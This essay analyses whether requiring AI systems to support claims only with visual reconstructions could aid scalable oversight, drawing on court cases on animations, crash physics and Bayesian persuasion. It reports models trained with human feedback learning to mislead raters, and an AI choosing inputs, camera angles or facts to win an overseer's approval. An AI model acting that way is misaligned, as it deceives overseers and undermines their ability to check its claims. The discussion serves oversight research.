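# Can Restricting AI Explanations to Visual Reconstructions Make Them Trustworthy Evidence?

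## The proposal and the argument for it

The visual restriction is a rule for AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Under this rule, a model may support its claims only with reconstructions, not with free argument in words. A reconstruction is a constructed picture or video that purports to show how an event happened or will happen, such as simulated footage of a car crash or a rendering of a future flood. A person or group, called the overseer, watches the footage and decides whether to accept what the system claims or plans. The rule belongs to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. Courts have longer experience with reconstructions, since judges have had to decide since the 1980s when jurors may see computer reconstructions of accidents.

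### An overseer who cannot check

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), describes an incident commander at two in the morning who must work out which evacuation routes are still passable as a wildfire nears a suburb. Suppose an AI system tells the commander that the eastern road will stay open until four. The commander cannot verify this before acting and has only the system's explanation to go on, but the system may have learned to give whatever explanations people find convincing.

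Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that human raters approve of. When raters cannot tell whether an answer is right, they may approve of wrong ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training raised human approval by 6.0 to 9.4 points on question answering, depending on the reward used, and by 14.3 points on programming tasks, while correctness barely changed. Wrong answers also became more convincing on question answering, where evaluators marked more incorrect arguments as correct with complete confidence. Models optimised for the intended goal itself misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause.

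Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, an essay from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog, describes the general problem. Suppose an action counts as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its merits and alternatives. If AI systems write the explanations, and training selects for compelling ones, the person has to tell good actions from bad ones by hearing the most persuasive case for each. Christiano leaves open whether that is possible even in principle, or whether there will always be some conclusions that a system can reach but cannot justify to someone else.

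*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main responses: AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems, debate (two systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge), rewards for correct reasoning steps as well as final answers, and inspection of a model's internals. In all but the last, the overseer still mostly reads or listens to words. The visual restriction would replace those words with visual reconstructions.

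### What the rule allows

The model still states its claim in words, because the overseer has to know what the footage shows. Everything it offers in support must be a reconstruction. It may show the fire front advancing, the smoke, and the cars on the eastern road, but it may not add a narrator or a paragraph on why its forecast is better than the county's. A clock and a scale bar in the corner of the frame seem harmless, but a green label reading "safe" is not allowed because it is an argument.

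The rule as stated leaves open whether the overseer also gets the input values used to produce the footage. A sensible version would require them, because a commander could then compare an assumed wind speed with a weather station's reading.

Restricting explanations to visual reconstructions is different from adding pictures to a written argument. An illustrated report still persuades mainly through its prose. The text explains any picture that is thin or ambiguous, and a reader already convinced by the text may hardly look at the pictures. Under the visual restriction, whatever the footage fails to show goes unsupported. Claims about a probability, or the average result of a policy over thirty years, would therefore get no support even when they are true, because no one can film these things.

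### Where the idea comes from

No published proposal appears to set out exactly this rule, so it has to be assembled from related work, most of which includes one half of the idea.

The most similar work comes from psychology and law. *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, by Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues, describes a system that would take in security-camera footage, sound and witness statements from a road accident, build a three-dimensional reconstruction, and answer causal questions by rendering what would have happened otherwise. If asked whether speeding caused the crash, it would show the same street with a slower car. The paper is about a technology they expected, since no single system could then both reconstruct an event and simulate alternatives to it. They did not propose to forbid the system to argue in words.

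Other researchers have had people oversee AI systems by judging imagined behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which synthesises things an agent might do, asks a user to label them good, unsafe or neutral, and trains the agent on the labels before it acts in the world. They tested it with simulated users. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used real ones, who drove a car for a few minutes inside a simulator learned from recorded drives, then compared pairs of clips and explained their choices to the system in words. Davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposes a more ambitious plan, in which AI services would build models of the world that people can review. As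 *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* summarises the plan, people would say how desirable various future states would be before any system plans towards them.

A small literature addresses the other half of the idea, limiting the form in which a system may make its case. *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* suggests that people could require AI systems to propose only functions built with a restricted tool. *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm* proposes asking an untrusted system for transparent, testable programs, including simulators, instead of answers that it then argues for. This second proposal resembles the visual restriction, but the overseer gets a program to inspect instead of a film to watch.

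### From claim to picture

In January 1982, World Airways Flight 30 skidded off a wet runway at Logan Airport and into Boston Harbor. An engineering firm, Failure Analysis Associates, later used data from the flight recorder to animate the landing as the pilot would have seen it, and added the cockpit voice recording. Sullivan (1989) cites the film in *Computer-Generated Re-enactments as Evidence in Accident Cases* and explains how people make such exhibits. An expert collects the physical data and works out what happened. An animator turns the expert's conclusions into images, and a lawyer shows them to the jury. The expert specifies each object's position only at certain "benchmark" moments, and software uses Newtonian physics to compute the motion in between. Once the scene is in the computer, the animator can draw the same crash from overhead, from the driver's seat or from the pavement.

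With an AI system in place of the expert, the chain has the same links:

footage = E(C(G(s, x)))

Here s is the scenario, x the input values, G the simulator or video generator that carries the scene forward, C the camera and E the editing. Physics is relevant to G and limits which input values are possible. Someone must choose the scenario, the camera, the editing and the input values within those limits, and it matters a good deal who does.

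| Step | In an accident case | Under the visual restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario: which course of events to show | The expert | The model, unless the overseer names the scenario |
| Input values: speeds, friction, timing | The expert, from measurements and witnesses | The model, wherever the evidence leaves a value open |
| Simulator or generator | The software's makers and the animator | The overseer, if he or she supplies a fixed simulator; otherwise the model or its developer |
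| Camera: viewpoint and framing | The side offering the exhibit | The model, unless the overseer can move the camera |
| Editing: start, end, speed, cuts | The side offering the exhibit | The model, unless the overseer demands uncut footage |

Errors can enter early in the chain without any intent to deceive. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes RoboGen, in which language models invent tasks for a robot, set up the scene and define success. The robot then learns each task in a physics simulator. Of 155 generated tasks, 6 had a faulty breakdown into steps or a faulty measure of success. That rate is low, but an overseer who saw only the footage would see a robot moving according to physics in all 155.

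ReQueST shows in mathematical terms what control over the choice of footage amounts to. Reddy and colleagues picked each clip by searching for the course of events τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the likelihood that a learned model of the environment assigns to τ, and J(τ) estimates how useful the user's verdict on it would be. One version of J, for instance, favours behaviour that the system currently rates highly, so that the user can catch it if the rating is wrong. The number λ sets the weight on realism. At zero, the search can return clips that make no sense to a viewer; at a high value, it never reaches the interesting cases. Now put the overseer's expected approval in place of J. The same expression then describes a model that has learned to win approval and selects its own evidence: it shows the most persuasive clip among the plausible ones. Realism does not prevent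 this, because the formula already includes it.

### Three versions

Predicted sensor footage is what a particular camera would record if the system carried out a plan. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, start with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a search for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. In the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the model is trained to predict what comes next in a video from its opening. With predicted footage, the model can't choose the viewpoint because people have fixed the camera in place, but the evidence is limited to what that camera can record.

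A physics simulator computes its output from equations that people wrote and can inspect. A person or model specifies the objects and starting conditions, the program calculates what follows, and a renderer draws it. Zhang and colleagues call conventional simulation mature, but building each environment is slow, specialist work.

A learned video generator has no such equations and instead produces frames from patterns in its training footage. Zhang and colleagues classify systems that generate images or video from a prompt or viewpoint as renderers, and warn that developers optimise them for plausibility rather than underlying truth. A generator and a sensor predictor may be much the same kind of neural network, but their developers score them against different things, and the predictor is scored against what a real camera went on to record. A system's category can also change with its use.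 According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), one generator that responds to actions can produce training data, evaluate a robot's behaviour before deployment, or respond directly to a person. An overseer may therefore end up relying on footage from a system built to train robots.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the visual restriction rests on five premises.

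1. A picture must settle details that words can leave vague, so falsehoods are easier to catch. "The driver should have gone slower" commits a speaker to very little. To render it, a program needs a speed and a moment at which the car slows down. Kirfel and colleagues run into exactly this problem, and suggest either the smallest change that brings the car within the limit or several runs, at 5, 10 and 15 miles per hour below the actual speed. Each added detail gives the overseer something to compare with the known facts. Some of those details, though, will be ones that the system had to make up.

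2. What matters to the decision would show. If fire is going to block the eastern road, honest footage of the road has fire in it. The premise is plausible for events with visible outcomes. It fails in the example discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, where a hacked camera goes on showing a diamond that thieves have already taken.

3. The picture follows from what the model believes and from how the world works. "Believes" is shorthand for the internal estimates that drive the model's other outputs and its actions. There are two conditions here, and footage can meet one without the other. A simulator can calculate a crash flawlessly from a speed that the model itself estimates to be wrong.

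4. People judge pictures better than they judge an expert's words. Almost everyone has watched objects fall and collide since infancy, and few have learned to assess a fire scientist's reasoning. The driving experiments by Kazantzidis and colleagues lend this some support: preferences between clips produced better driving than other kinds of feedback did, and adding safety reasons could make it safer. But the dangers were grass, potholes and other cars, all in plain view, and nobody had chosen the clips to fool the user. Sullivan feared the reverse for juries, that they would accept an almost eerily realistic re-enactment without question, partly because a computer had made it.

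5. Testing can find the errors that remain. Kirfel and colleagues propose withholding one camera's footage of an accident, reconstructing the scene from the others, and comparing the result with the withheld view. Another of their tests gives the system the first part of a video and checks its prediction of the rest. Such tests need recordings of what really happened, and a plan that no one has carried out has none. For learned simulators the tools are also immature: in July 2026 Zhang and colleagues found no benchmark adequate for judging one for safety-critical use.

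The argument depends most on the third premise. If the footage does not come from the model's own estimates, even an observant overseer may find nothing wrong with it, because a false film is as detailed as a true one, whereas vagueness in a verbal explanation is at least noticeable.

### Why courts are a useful comparison

Christiano suggested studying AI explanation by using people as a stand-in for AI. The experts in his model case care about neither the user nor the truth. The user understands little of the subject, has little time, and controls only the experts' incentives, for example by paying a second expert to argue against the first. A trial over a car crash is close to this case, because jurors without engineering training decide what happened, the experts work for the parties, and each party wants its exhibits to persuade. When Sullivan wrote, only one reported American decision,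 *People v. McHugh* (1984), had directly addressed whether a jury may see a computer-generated re-enactment of an accident, but courts have built up a long record since.

The comparison has limits, some of which Arbital lists. Human experts may follow the norms of civil discourse even when they would gain by breaking them, or they may be bad at deception. An AI system's thinking may also be far stranger to its overseer than an engineer's is to a juror. Courts seldom learn afterwards what happened, so their record is better evidence of what misleads people, and of which safeguards lawyers thought necessary, than of how often the pictures were true.

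One of those safeguards conflicts directly with the visual restriction. Sullivan explains that a re-enactment can go before a jury only if a witness sponsors it, either the expert who reconstructed the event or someone who saw it. The other side can then question that witness about every speed and angle in the film. An AI system under the visual restriction offers the film but gives no testimony, so removing its persuasive speech also removes the overseer's chance to cross-examine it. The overseer would have to compensate by obtaining the inputs and the software.

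## What an illustration, a simulation and a recording each prove

How much the inputs and software would help an overseer depends on the kind of picture. The commander, for example, needs to know whether the eastern road will stay open until four. A traffic camera beside the road makes a recording, which has to match what happened in front of the lens. A fire model makes a simulation by computing where the flames will be from the wind, slope and vegetation, and the simulation has to match the result of that calculation. If an AI system has concluded that the road will stay open and draws cars driving along it, the film is an illustration, which has to match the system's conclusion and can do so perfectly even if the road is about to burn.

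American courts require different proof for recordings, illustrations and simulations. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and its state counterparts, a party offering a recording must authenticate it by showing that the footage is what the party says it is. For an illustration, the sponsoring witness must confirm that it fairly depicts his or her account. A party offering a simulation must also prove its method. In *People v. Duenas* (2012), the Supreme Court of California explained that the party must first show that the relevant scientists generally accept any new technique behind the simulation. Federal courts apply Rule 702, which governs expert testimony.

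The extra proof makes sense because nobody can vouch for a simulation's content from memory. In the majority opinion in *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), Justice Newman gave the example of scientists who compute how an earthquake would affect a building from the building's height and materials and the earthquake's magnitude. No one saw the result happen, or held it as an opinion before the program ran. Questioning a witness about the result is of little use unless the questions cover the data and formulas behind it.

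### Films of what an expert believes

In January 2001 Michael Serge, a former lieutenant of detectives in Scranton, Pennsylvania, shot his wife Jennifer three times at their home. He said she had attacked him with a knife. Prosecutors argued that he had murdered her and then used his police experience to stage the scene, moving her body and putting a knife on the floor nearby. They showed the jury a fifteen-second animation in which he shoots her in the lower back and then through the heart as she kneels. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the conviction.

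The animator had worked from measurements of the room and the opinions of a pathologist and a state trooper. Some of the film was based on evidence. For example, the pathologist inferred that Jennifer Serge was kneeling partly because a scrape on her cheek fitted a fall onto her glasses from 18 to 24 inches. Nobody had data for other details, such as the exact position of each limb, so the animator chose them arbitrarily. The defence pointed this out in cross-examination, which the court considered the right place to raise it. The court held that a computer animation is admissible if it fairly and accurately represents the evidence it is meant to portray, if it is relevant, and if the danger of unfair prejudice does not outweigh its value as proof.

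Before the film ran, the trial judge explained to the jurors how it differed from a simulation. In a simulation, the judge said, a computer produces a conclusion from data and the laws of physics, whereas this film only depicted an opinion that the experts had already formed. The judge compared the film to a series of drawings that a witness sketches and then flips through. The judge also warned the jurors not to "confuse art with reality" and told them that the film was only as good as the testimony, data and assumptions behind it. They heard this warning again before deliberating. The majority relied heavily on these instructions and recommended them for future cases, but did not require them.

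The prosecution's film cost between $10,000 and $20,000. Serge could not afford a lawyer, and the state had given him $10,000 for his entire defence. His lawyers raised the disparity too late for the court to rule on it, but the justices still argued about it. The majority said a trial judge may take it into account, although a defendant has no right to money for a rival film. Chief Justice Cappy thought judges would often have to fund one. Justice Castille suggested excluding the prosecution's film whenever the defence cannot obtain an equivalent, and doubted that this one had shown the jury anything that testimony and diagrams could not. Justice Eakin replied that money has nothing to do with whether evidence is admissible. Serge's problem is harder for an overseer, who would probably have to get a competing reconstruction from another AI system.

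*Duenas* concerned the murder of Michael Hoenig, a Los Angeles County sheriff's deputy whom Enrique Parra Duenas shot in 1997. Carley Ward, an expert in the biomechanics of injury, and her son Parris, who made computer graphics, showed the jury a four-minute animation. The viewpoint mostly moved through still scenes with expressionless figures and red lines marking the bullets' paths. Autopsy photographs appeared between the scenes. The animation also had captions, including one that the visual restriction would forbid, which stated that the entry wound and the hole in the deputy's trousers showed that his knee was bent.

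Duenas objected that his position in the film was a guess. The film placed the gunman where the police had found shell casings, but casings can bounce, and people trying to save the deputy might have kicked them. The court answered that the film only had to represent the expert's opinion accurately, whether or not that opinion matched the actual shooting. If Duenas thought the casings were a poor guide, he had been free to challenge the expert at trial.

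That answer works in a courtroom because the expert is there to question. It would not reassure the commander, since a film can pass this test and still be wrong about the road. Courts have also limited its use. In *Dunkle v. State* (2006), an Oklahoma court found that admitting four animations was an error when the evidence did not adequately support the expert's conclusions and the judge had not told the jury how to evaluate the animations. The California judges distinguished that case from their own. By 2019 California's test, as the legal research service Alexi quotes it from *People v. Caro*, required the opinion itself to represent the evidence fairly.

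### Films that have to match the event

Some courts apply a stricter standard when a film is presented as a re-enactment of what happened. Russell (1996), in *Hinkle v. City of Clarksburg*, recounts an earlier case, *Gladhill v. General Motors*, in which a driver blamed faulty brakes for a crash into a utility pole. He had been driving at night, down a hill and into a sharp curve. General Motors filmed an experienced driver braking in daylight on a flat, straight test track. The appeals court rejected the film because the conditions were too different. The film was a recording of a real braking test, but not of the crash.

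*Hinkle* arose from a police shooting in West Virginia. Officer Lake shot Bea Wilson, who was drunk and armed with a shotgun, after a standoff at Wilson's apartment. Wilson's family said the bullet had hit him in the back. The officers said that Wilson had raised the gun and that Lake had shot him in the chest. A forensic animator's film showed the officers' version and ended with the bullet's path lined up with the wounds and a hole in the wall. The jury found for the officers.

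On appeal, the family argued that the film should have met the same standard as the General Motors footage. Russell could see no practical difference between a re-creation with real cars and one made on a computer, but he left the question open because the trial judge had told the jurors that they were seeing an expert's evaluation of the evidence. He adopted an earlier court's distinction between film that makes jurors believe they are watching the event again and film that they understand to be someone's opinion of it. Under this distinction, the category depends partly on the viewer, because an illustration becomes a re-creation for a juror who forgets the judge's warning.

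In *Sommervold v. Grevlos* (1994), the South Dakota Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude an animation that differed from the evidence. Two cyclists, Jon Sommervold and Dave Grevlos, had collided at dusk in Sioux Falls in 1986, and each sued the other. Grevlos offered the animation to illustrate his expert's testimony. It showed both bicycles travelling at 25 miles per hour, although the estimates in evidence ranged from 28 to 40. It also showed the collision in the wrong place, the injuries on the wrong sides of the riders' bodies, and a streetlight casting a sharp circle of light where the evidence described a diffuse ellipse.

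The South Dakota court said that an animation must reflect the witness's testimony and be "nearly identical" to the event. The California court later required only that an animation accurately represent the witness's opinion, even though the animations in both cases had the same stated purpose. The South Dakota court also upheld the exclusion of videos that Grevlos's side had shot on the same road six years later to show how far away a rider could see a bicycle light. One video was much darker than the conditions witnesses had described.

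### Federal Rule 107

Federal courts had no written standard for illustrations until Rule 107 took effect in December 2024. Under the rule, printed in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a judge may allow an "illustrative aid" unless the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury or wasted time substantially outweighs how much the aid helps people understand the evidence or argument. The word "substantially" favours the side offering the aid, because an aid that is slightly more misleading than helpful still passes this test.

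The drafters considered a stricter test that would have excluded any aid whose dangers outweighed its usefulness, but chose the same balance as Rule 403, the general rule on unfair prejudice. In reports to the Judicial Conference (2023), which sets policy for the federal courts, they explained that two different tests would cause confusion when the line between an aid and evidence is hard to draw. They also dropped a requirement to give the other side advance notice, after many practising lawyers called it burdensome, and left the matter to trial judges. An overseer has good reason to insist on notice because, as the committee concedes in its note, a complex aid presented without warning may leave the other side too little time to analyse it.

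An illustrative aid helps jurors follow a witness or a lawyer. It is not evidence, because nobody offers it to prove a disputed fact. It stays out of the jury room unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. The committee worried that jurors alone with an aid might misread its purpose or give too much weight to the witness who had used it. If the aid does go in, the judge must, on request, tell the jurors that it is not evidence. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids* (2026) applies the same rule in that state. The visual restriction would create the situation the committee wanted to avoid, because the overseer would decide while viewing the film with no witness present.

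### Exhibits that fit more than one category

The committee's note lists computer simulations among the things that can serve as illustrative aids, so a picture's category depends on its use as well as on how someone made it. Mondaq's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules of Evidence Leave Much Uncertain* gives the example of a prosecutor's flow chart that traces money through hundreds of bank records, which could be proof of what the records contain or only an aid to explaining them. *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025) describes a trade secrets dispute over videos of screenshots from two computer programs. The judge held that the videos could be evidence if the party authenticated the screenshots, and could otherwise still serve as illustrative aids. The frames would be the same either way, so the videos' category depended on proof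 of where the screenshots came from.

Exhibits that are part calculated and part drawn are harder to classify. In the *Duenas* film, Carley Ward had worked out the order of the first four shots from the likely posture of the deputy's body when each wound occurred. Her son admitted that they had numbered the last three arbitrarily. The film showed all seven in the same style. The court treated the whole film as an animation and reasoned that the guesses were harmless, since the last three shots had injured no one and the jury knew about the numbering. The two are mixed more finely in Sullivan's re-enactments, where software fills in the motion between the expert's benchmark moments.

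It would be better to classify such an exhibit piece by piece. Maley reports in *Here's how to adjust to new Federal Rule of Evidence 107* that a federal judge in California did something like this in December 2024. The judge excluded an animated presentation that experts on both sides had relied on, but let the parties use individual slides if they could justify each one. An overseer could ask for every object in a reconstruction to be labelled as measured, calculated, or invented to fill the frame. An AI system could draw the invented parts in grey. Since the system might label parts dishonestly, the overseer would need to rerun the calculations and compare the measured parts with the instrument readings.

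Even a fully calculated part of a reconstruction depends on its inputs. If the tyre grip was guessed, the calculated stopping distance shows only what would have happened at that grip.

A realistic rendering of a bare opinion has the opposite problem, because it may look like a recording even though nothing in it is calculated. The Pennsylvania court admitted the *Serge* film partly because it was so plain. The film had no sound, facial expressions, blood or lifelike movement, and stock figures represented the husband and wife. Even so, the defence complained that it showed Serge in a combat-style crouch, gripping the gun with both hands. A photorealistic version would also have had to show Serge's expression, how fast he moved and how his wife reacted to the first shot. If the experts had no opinion on these things, the film would add details that were not in the account it was supposed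 to depict. More realism can therefore make an illustration less accurate, even by the lenient standard of *Duenas*.

### Classifying what an AI system produces

The difference between an illustration and a simulation can be put in terms of probability. Suppose the AI system has already told the commander that the road will stay open, and then shows a film of it open. The film should change the commander's odds as follows:

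odds after the film = odds before the film × P(film | road stays open) / P(film | road closes)

P(film | road stays open) is the chance that the commander would see this film if the road will stay open, given that the system has made its claim. If a video generator works from the claim alone, that chance is the same whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then one, so the film does not change the odds that the road will stay open, however realistic it looks.

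Suppose a simulator takes its wind speed from a weather station and its terrain from a survey. It shows the road open in 90 per cent of fires that leave the road open, and in 30 per cent of fires that close it. The simulator is three times as likely to show an open road when the road really is open, so a commander who began with even odds should now put the chance of an open road at 75 per cent. But if the AI system can adjust the unmeasured inputs and rerun the simulator until the road stays open, it can produce a film of an open road whether or not the real one is open. Both percentages then rise towards 100, and the film leaves the commander close to even odds.

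The data need to be independent of the claim, like a wind speed recorded by a weather station rather than one the system picked to suit its conclusion.

| AI output | Kind of picture | What it adds to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A video generator's rendering of the system's conclusion | Illustration | No support |
| A physics simulator's output from values that the system chose | A simulation in form, but little more than an illustration as proof | At most, a sign that the claimed outcome is physically possible |
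| A physics simulator's output from independent readings | Simulation | Support, if the program and the readings are sound |
| A learned model's prediction of what a camera will show | Simulation | Support, if its past predictions in similar conditions were accurate |
| Footage from a camera at the scene | Recording | Direct evidence of what was in view, if authentic |

Predicted camera footage is the easiest of these to misclassify because it has the angle, grain and time stamp of a recording. But the event hasn't happened yet, so no sensor could have recorded it. An overseer who has to approve plans will therefore always be choosing between illustrations and simulations.

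### Whether an illustration can still expose mistakes

The first premise of the case for the visual restriction is that a picture must settle details. If so, even an illustration with no new data may reveal a mistake, and *Sommervold* supports this objection. "They collided near the centre of the road" fits almost any version of that crash, but the animation committed Grevlos's side to a speed, a spot on the road and a point of impact, and each of them conflicted with the evidence. If a false claim is more likely than a true one to produce a film that contradicts known facts, then a film that doesn't contradict them raises the ratio in the formula above one. Strictly, then, an illustration adds no support only for a viewer who checks nothing.

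But the check requires facts from outside the film. The court could tell that the animation showed the wrong point of impact because nobody disputed that the riders had collided right side to right side. The commander may have no comparable facts about a road that is still hidden by smoke.

A film's makers can also remove the inconsistencies before anyone else sees it. Justice Castille noted that the *Serge* animator kept changing the film until it satisfied the prosecution's witnesses. An AI system could go through thousands of drafts in the same way, and it would have most of the facts the overseer might check.

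Moreover, several different films may be consistent with the same evidence. The doctor who performed the autopsy on Hoenig testified that the angle of the fatal wound fitted two scenarios: a level shot while the deputy leaned forward at 45 degrees, or a downward shot while he was on his knees.

Inconsistencies can also lead an overseer to reject a true claim. The wrong speed in Grevlos's film did not show that he was wrong about which lane he had been riding in. When an AI system has to invent details to fill a frame, some of them will be false even if its claim is true, so it would be a mistake to reject the claim because of a misplaced streetlight. An illustration is useful mainly as a list of details to check, and passing a check should raise the overseer's confidence only if a false account would probably have failed it.

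## How a physically correct reconstruction can still mislead

A simulation leaves its maker less freedom than an illustration, because its speeds, times and distances have to agree with one another. This seems to support the first premise of the argument for restricting explanations to visuals, that a picture must specify details. But a picture must also specify details that nobody knows. A film has to show a car at one speed, and it looks the same whether someone measured that speed or guessed it.

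In *Admitting computer animations*, Chatterjee describes how making a picture more complex introduces guesses. A still picture of a baseball contains no conclusions. To animate a home run that may have hit someone, the animator has to choose a speed and a path for the ball, even if the dispute is about how hard the ball hit the person, or whether it hit them at all.

### One skid, many speeds

Suppose a driver brakes hard on a road with a 70 km/h limit. The wheels lock, and the car slides to a stop, leaving a skid mark 30 metres long and hitting a pedestrian on the way. A court wants to know whether the driver was speeding. Friction with the road turns the car's energy of motion into heat, so the length of the skid gives the speed at which it began:

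½mv² = fmgs, and therefore v = √(2fgs)

Here m is the car's mass, v its speed, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and s the length of the skid. The coefficient of friction, f, measures how well the tyres grip the road. The mass cancels out, so f is the only unknown needed to calculate the speed. The car was travelling at about 62 km/h if f is 0.5, and about 78 km/h if f is 0.8.

Both values are reasonable. Marks (2016), in *Pavement Skid Resistance Measurement and Analysis in the Forensic Context*, reprints tables that crash investigators use when nobody has tested the road. For worn asphalt at these speeds, one table gives 0.55 to 0.70 when dry and 0.40 to 0.65 when wet, while new dry asphalt can reach 1.0. A test skid soon after the crash would narrow the range, but probably not to a single number. Marks reports that different measuring devices give different results on the same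 surface under the same conditions, and that investigators do not agree on which to use.

The driver also needed time to react before braking. According to the Royal Society's *Forensic collision investigation* (2022), a guide for British judges, an alert driver in daylight may take from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds or more, and there is no scientific basis for assigning a precise figure to a particular case. Even a range of 1 to 2 seconds makes a large difference to where the car was when the driver first noticed the pedestrian.

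| Friction | Speed when the skid began | Distance travelled in a 1-second reaction | Distance travelled in a 2-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 km/h | 17 m | 34 m |
| 0.65 | 70 km/h | 20 m | 39 m |
| 0.8 | 78 km/h | 22 m | 43 m |

The admissible set contains every combination of input values consistent with the known facts. ("Admissible" here does not refer to whether a court admits an exhibit.) In this example, the set contains every pairing of a friction value between 0.5 and 0.8 with a reaction time between 1 and 2 seconds. A simulator can turn any of these pairs into a physically correct film, but some films show the driver within the speed limit and others show the driver well above it.

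Every film reproduces the skid mark exactly, so comparing them with it does not help to choose between them. A fast car on a grippy road and a slower car on a slippery one can both stop in 30 metres. The Royal Society explains that experts often run a simulation, compare the result with the marks at the scene, and adjust the starting conditions until the two match. Here an expert could get a perfect match at any friction value in the range.

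This is a serious problem for the first premise. The known facts fix some details, such as the length of the skid, so those are the same in every film. The film's maker is free to choose the rest, and the overseer has no way to check them.

### Whether speeding caused the crash

The two unknowns also interact. Suppose friction was 0.8, which means the driver was certainly speeding, and the car hit the stationary pedestrian 21 metres into the skid. The court asks whether the car would have stopped in time at 70 km/h. At that speed, it would have needed 24 metres to brake, plus the distance covered during the driver's reaction.

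If the driver's reaction time was 1 second, the driver first noticed the pedestrian from about 43 metres away. At the legal speed, the car would have needed 43.5 metres to stop, so it would have hit the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. If the reaction time was 2 seconds, the driver noticed the pedestrian from about 64 metres away, and at the legal speed the car would have stopped in 63 metres, before reaching the pedestrian. The speeding matters more with the slower reaction because the car travelled at the excess speed for longer before the driver braked.

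Kirfel and colleagues describe a system that answers causal questions by rendering what would have happened otherwise. A system like this would therefore give opposite answers for two ordinary reaction times, each with a convincing film.

Real cases usually offer more evidence than one skid mark, but it may not be enough. Davis (2001), in *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding*, analysed eight real collisions between cars and pedestrians on roads with a 60 km/h limit. The evidence included skid marks, the distance from the impact to where the pedestrian came to rest, and the severity of the injuries. Davis allowed friction to vary from 0.45 to 1.0 and reaction time from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, then calculated the probability that each driver was speeding. The probabilities ranged from 9 to 91 per cent, and in four of the eight cases Davis could not say whether obeying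 the limit would have prevented the collision.

Davis also tried fixed values, which a film requires. Using the midpoint of each range, he found that obeying the speed limit would have prevented three of the collisions. The fixed values from an earlier investigation, which used a slightly different braking model, implied that it would have prevented only one.

### Choosing among true films

In the skid case, a prosecutor would show the film made with friction of 0.8, and the defence would show the one made with 0.5. Both films would be physically correct. A neutral expert might take the midpoint, 0.65, which gives a speed of 70.4 km/h, less than half a kilometre per hour over the limit. Lowering the friction to 0.64 would put the driver under the limit, and no viewer could tell that film from the one made with 0.65.

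Whoever makes the reconstruction must also choose the camera position. From above, the pedestrian is in plain view, and the driver seems to have ignored an obvious danger. From the driver's seat, a parked van may hide the pedestrian until late. Even that view cannot reproduce what the driver perceived. The Royal Society's guide points out that anyone who reconstructs a crash knows there was something to detect, whereas the driver did not, and it suggests that courts ask whether videos come with a warning about this.

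Playback speed can also mislead. At half speed, an ordinary reaction time of 1.5 seconds lasts 3 seconds on screen, which could make an alert driver look careless. With just three friction values, three reaction times, four camera positions and two playback speeds, the presenter can choose from 72 physically correct films, and the jury may see only one of them.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can select facts in this way. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. At the start, the target doesn't know four of the nine relevant facts. The target would choose the persuader's proposal after learning two particular facts, but a different one after learning everything, so the persuader wins by revealing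 only some of the facts.

The researchers first tested o3, an older OpenAI model, against a program that responded only to relevant facts. The model excelled when it could see what the program knew and valued, but did no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. With human targets, o3 did better than human persuaders, but some of that success may have come from rhetoric, which the visual restriction is supposed to remove. The success against the program is more worrying for an overseer who watches films, because it did not depend on rhetoric. An AI system will often know what its overseer has seen and what would make the overseer approve, as in the skid case, where everyone knows that the limit is 70.

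### A prosecutor who never lies

A sensible overseer can allow for selection, just as jurors can discount films they know the prosecutor picked to secure convictions. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this helps less than one might expect. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons perfectly.

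Suppose that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the guilty 30 per cent. The prosecutor can do better than either with a less accurate test. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but it also points to guilt for some fraction x of innocent defendants. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a defendant is guilty after such a result is

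P(guilty | test points to guilt) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

When the test points to a defendant, the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7x to be no more than 0.3. The prosecutor therefore sets x, the probability that the test points to an innocent defendant, at 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the test points to all 30 who are guilty and to 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts 60 people, half of them wrongly, and acquits 40, all of them innocent.

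The judge makes no mistake in reasoning but gains nothing from the investigation. The judge decides 70 out of 100 cases correctly, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

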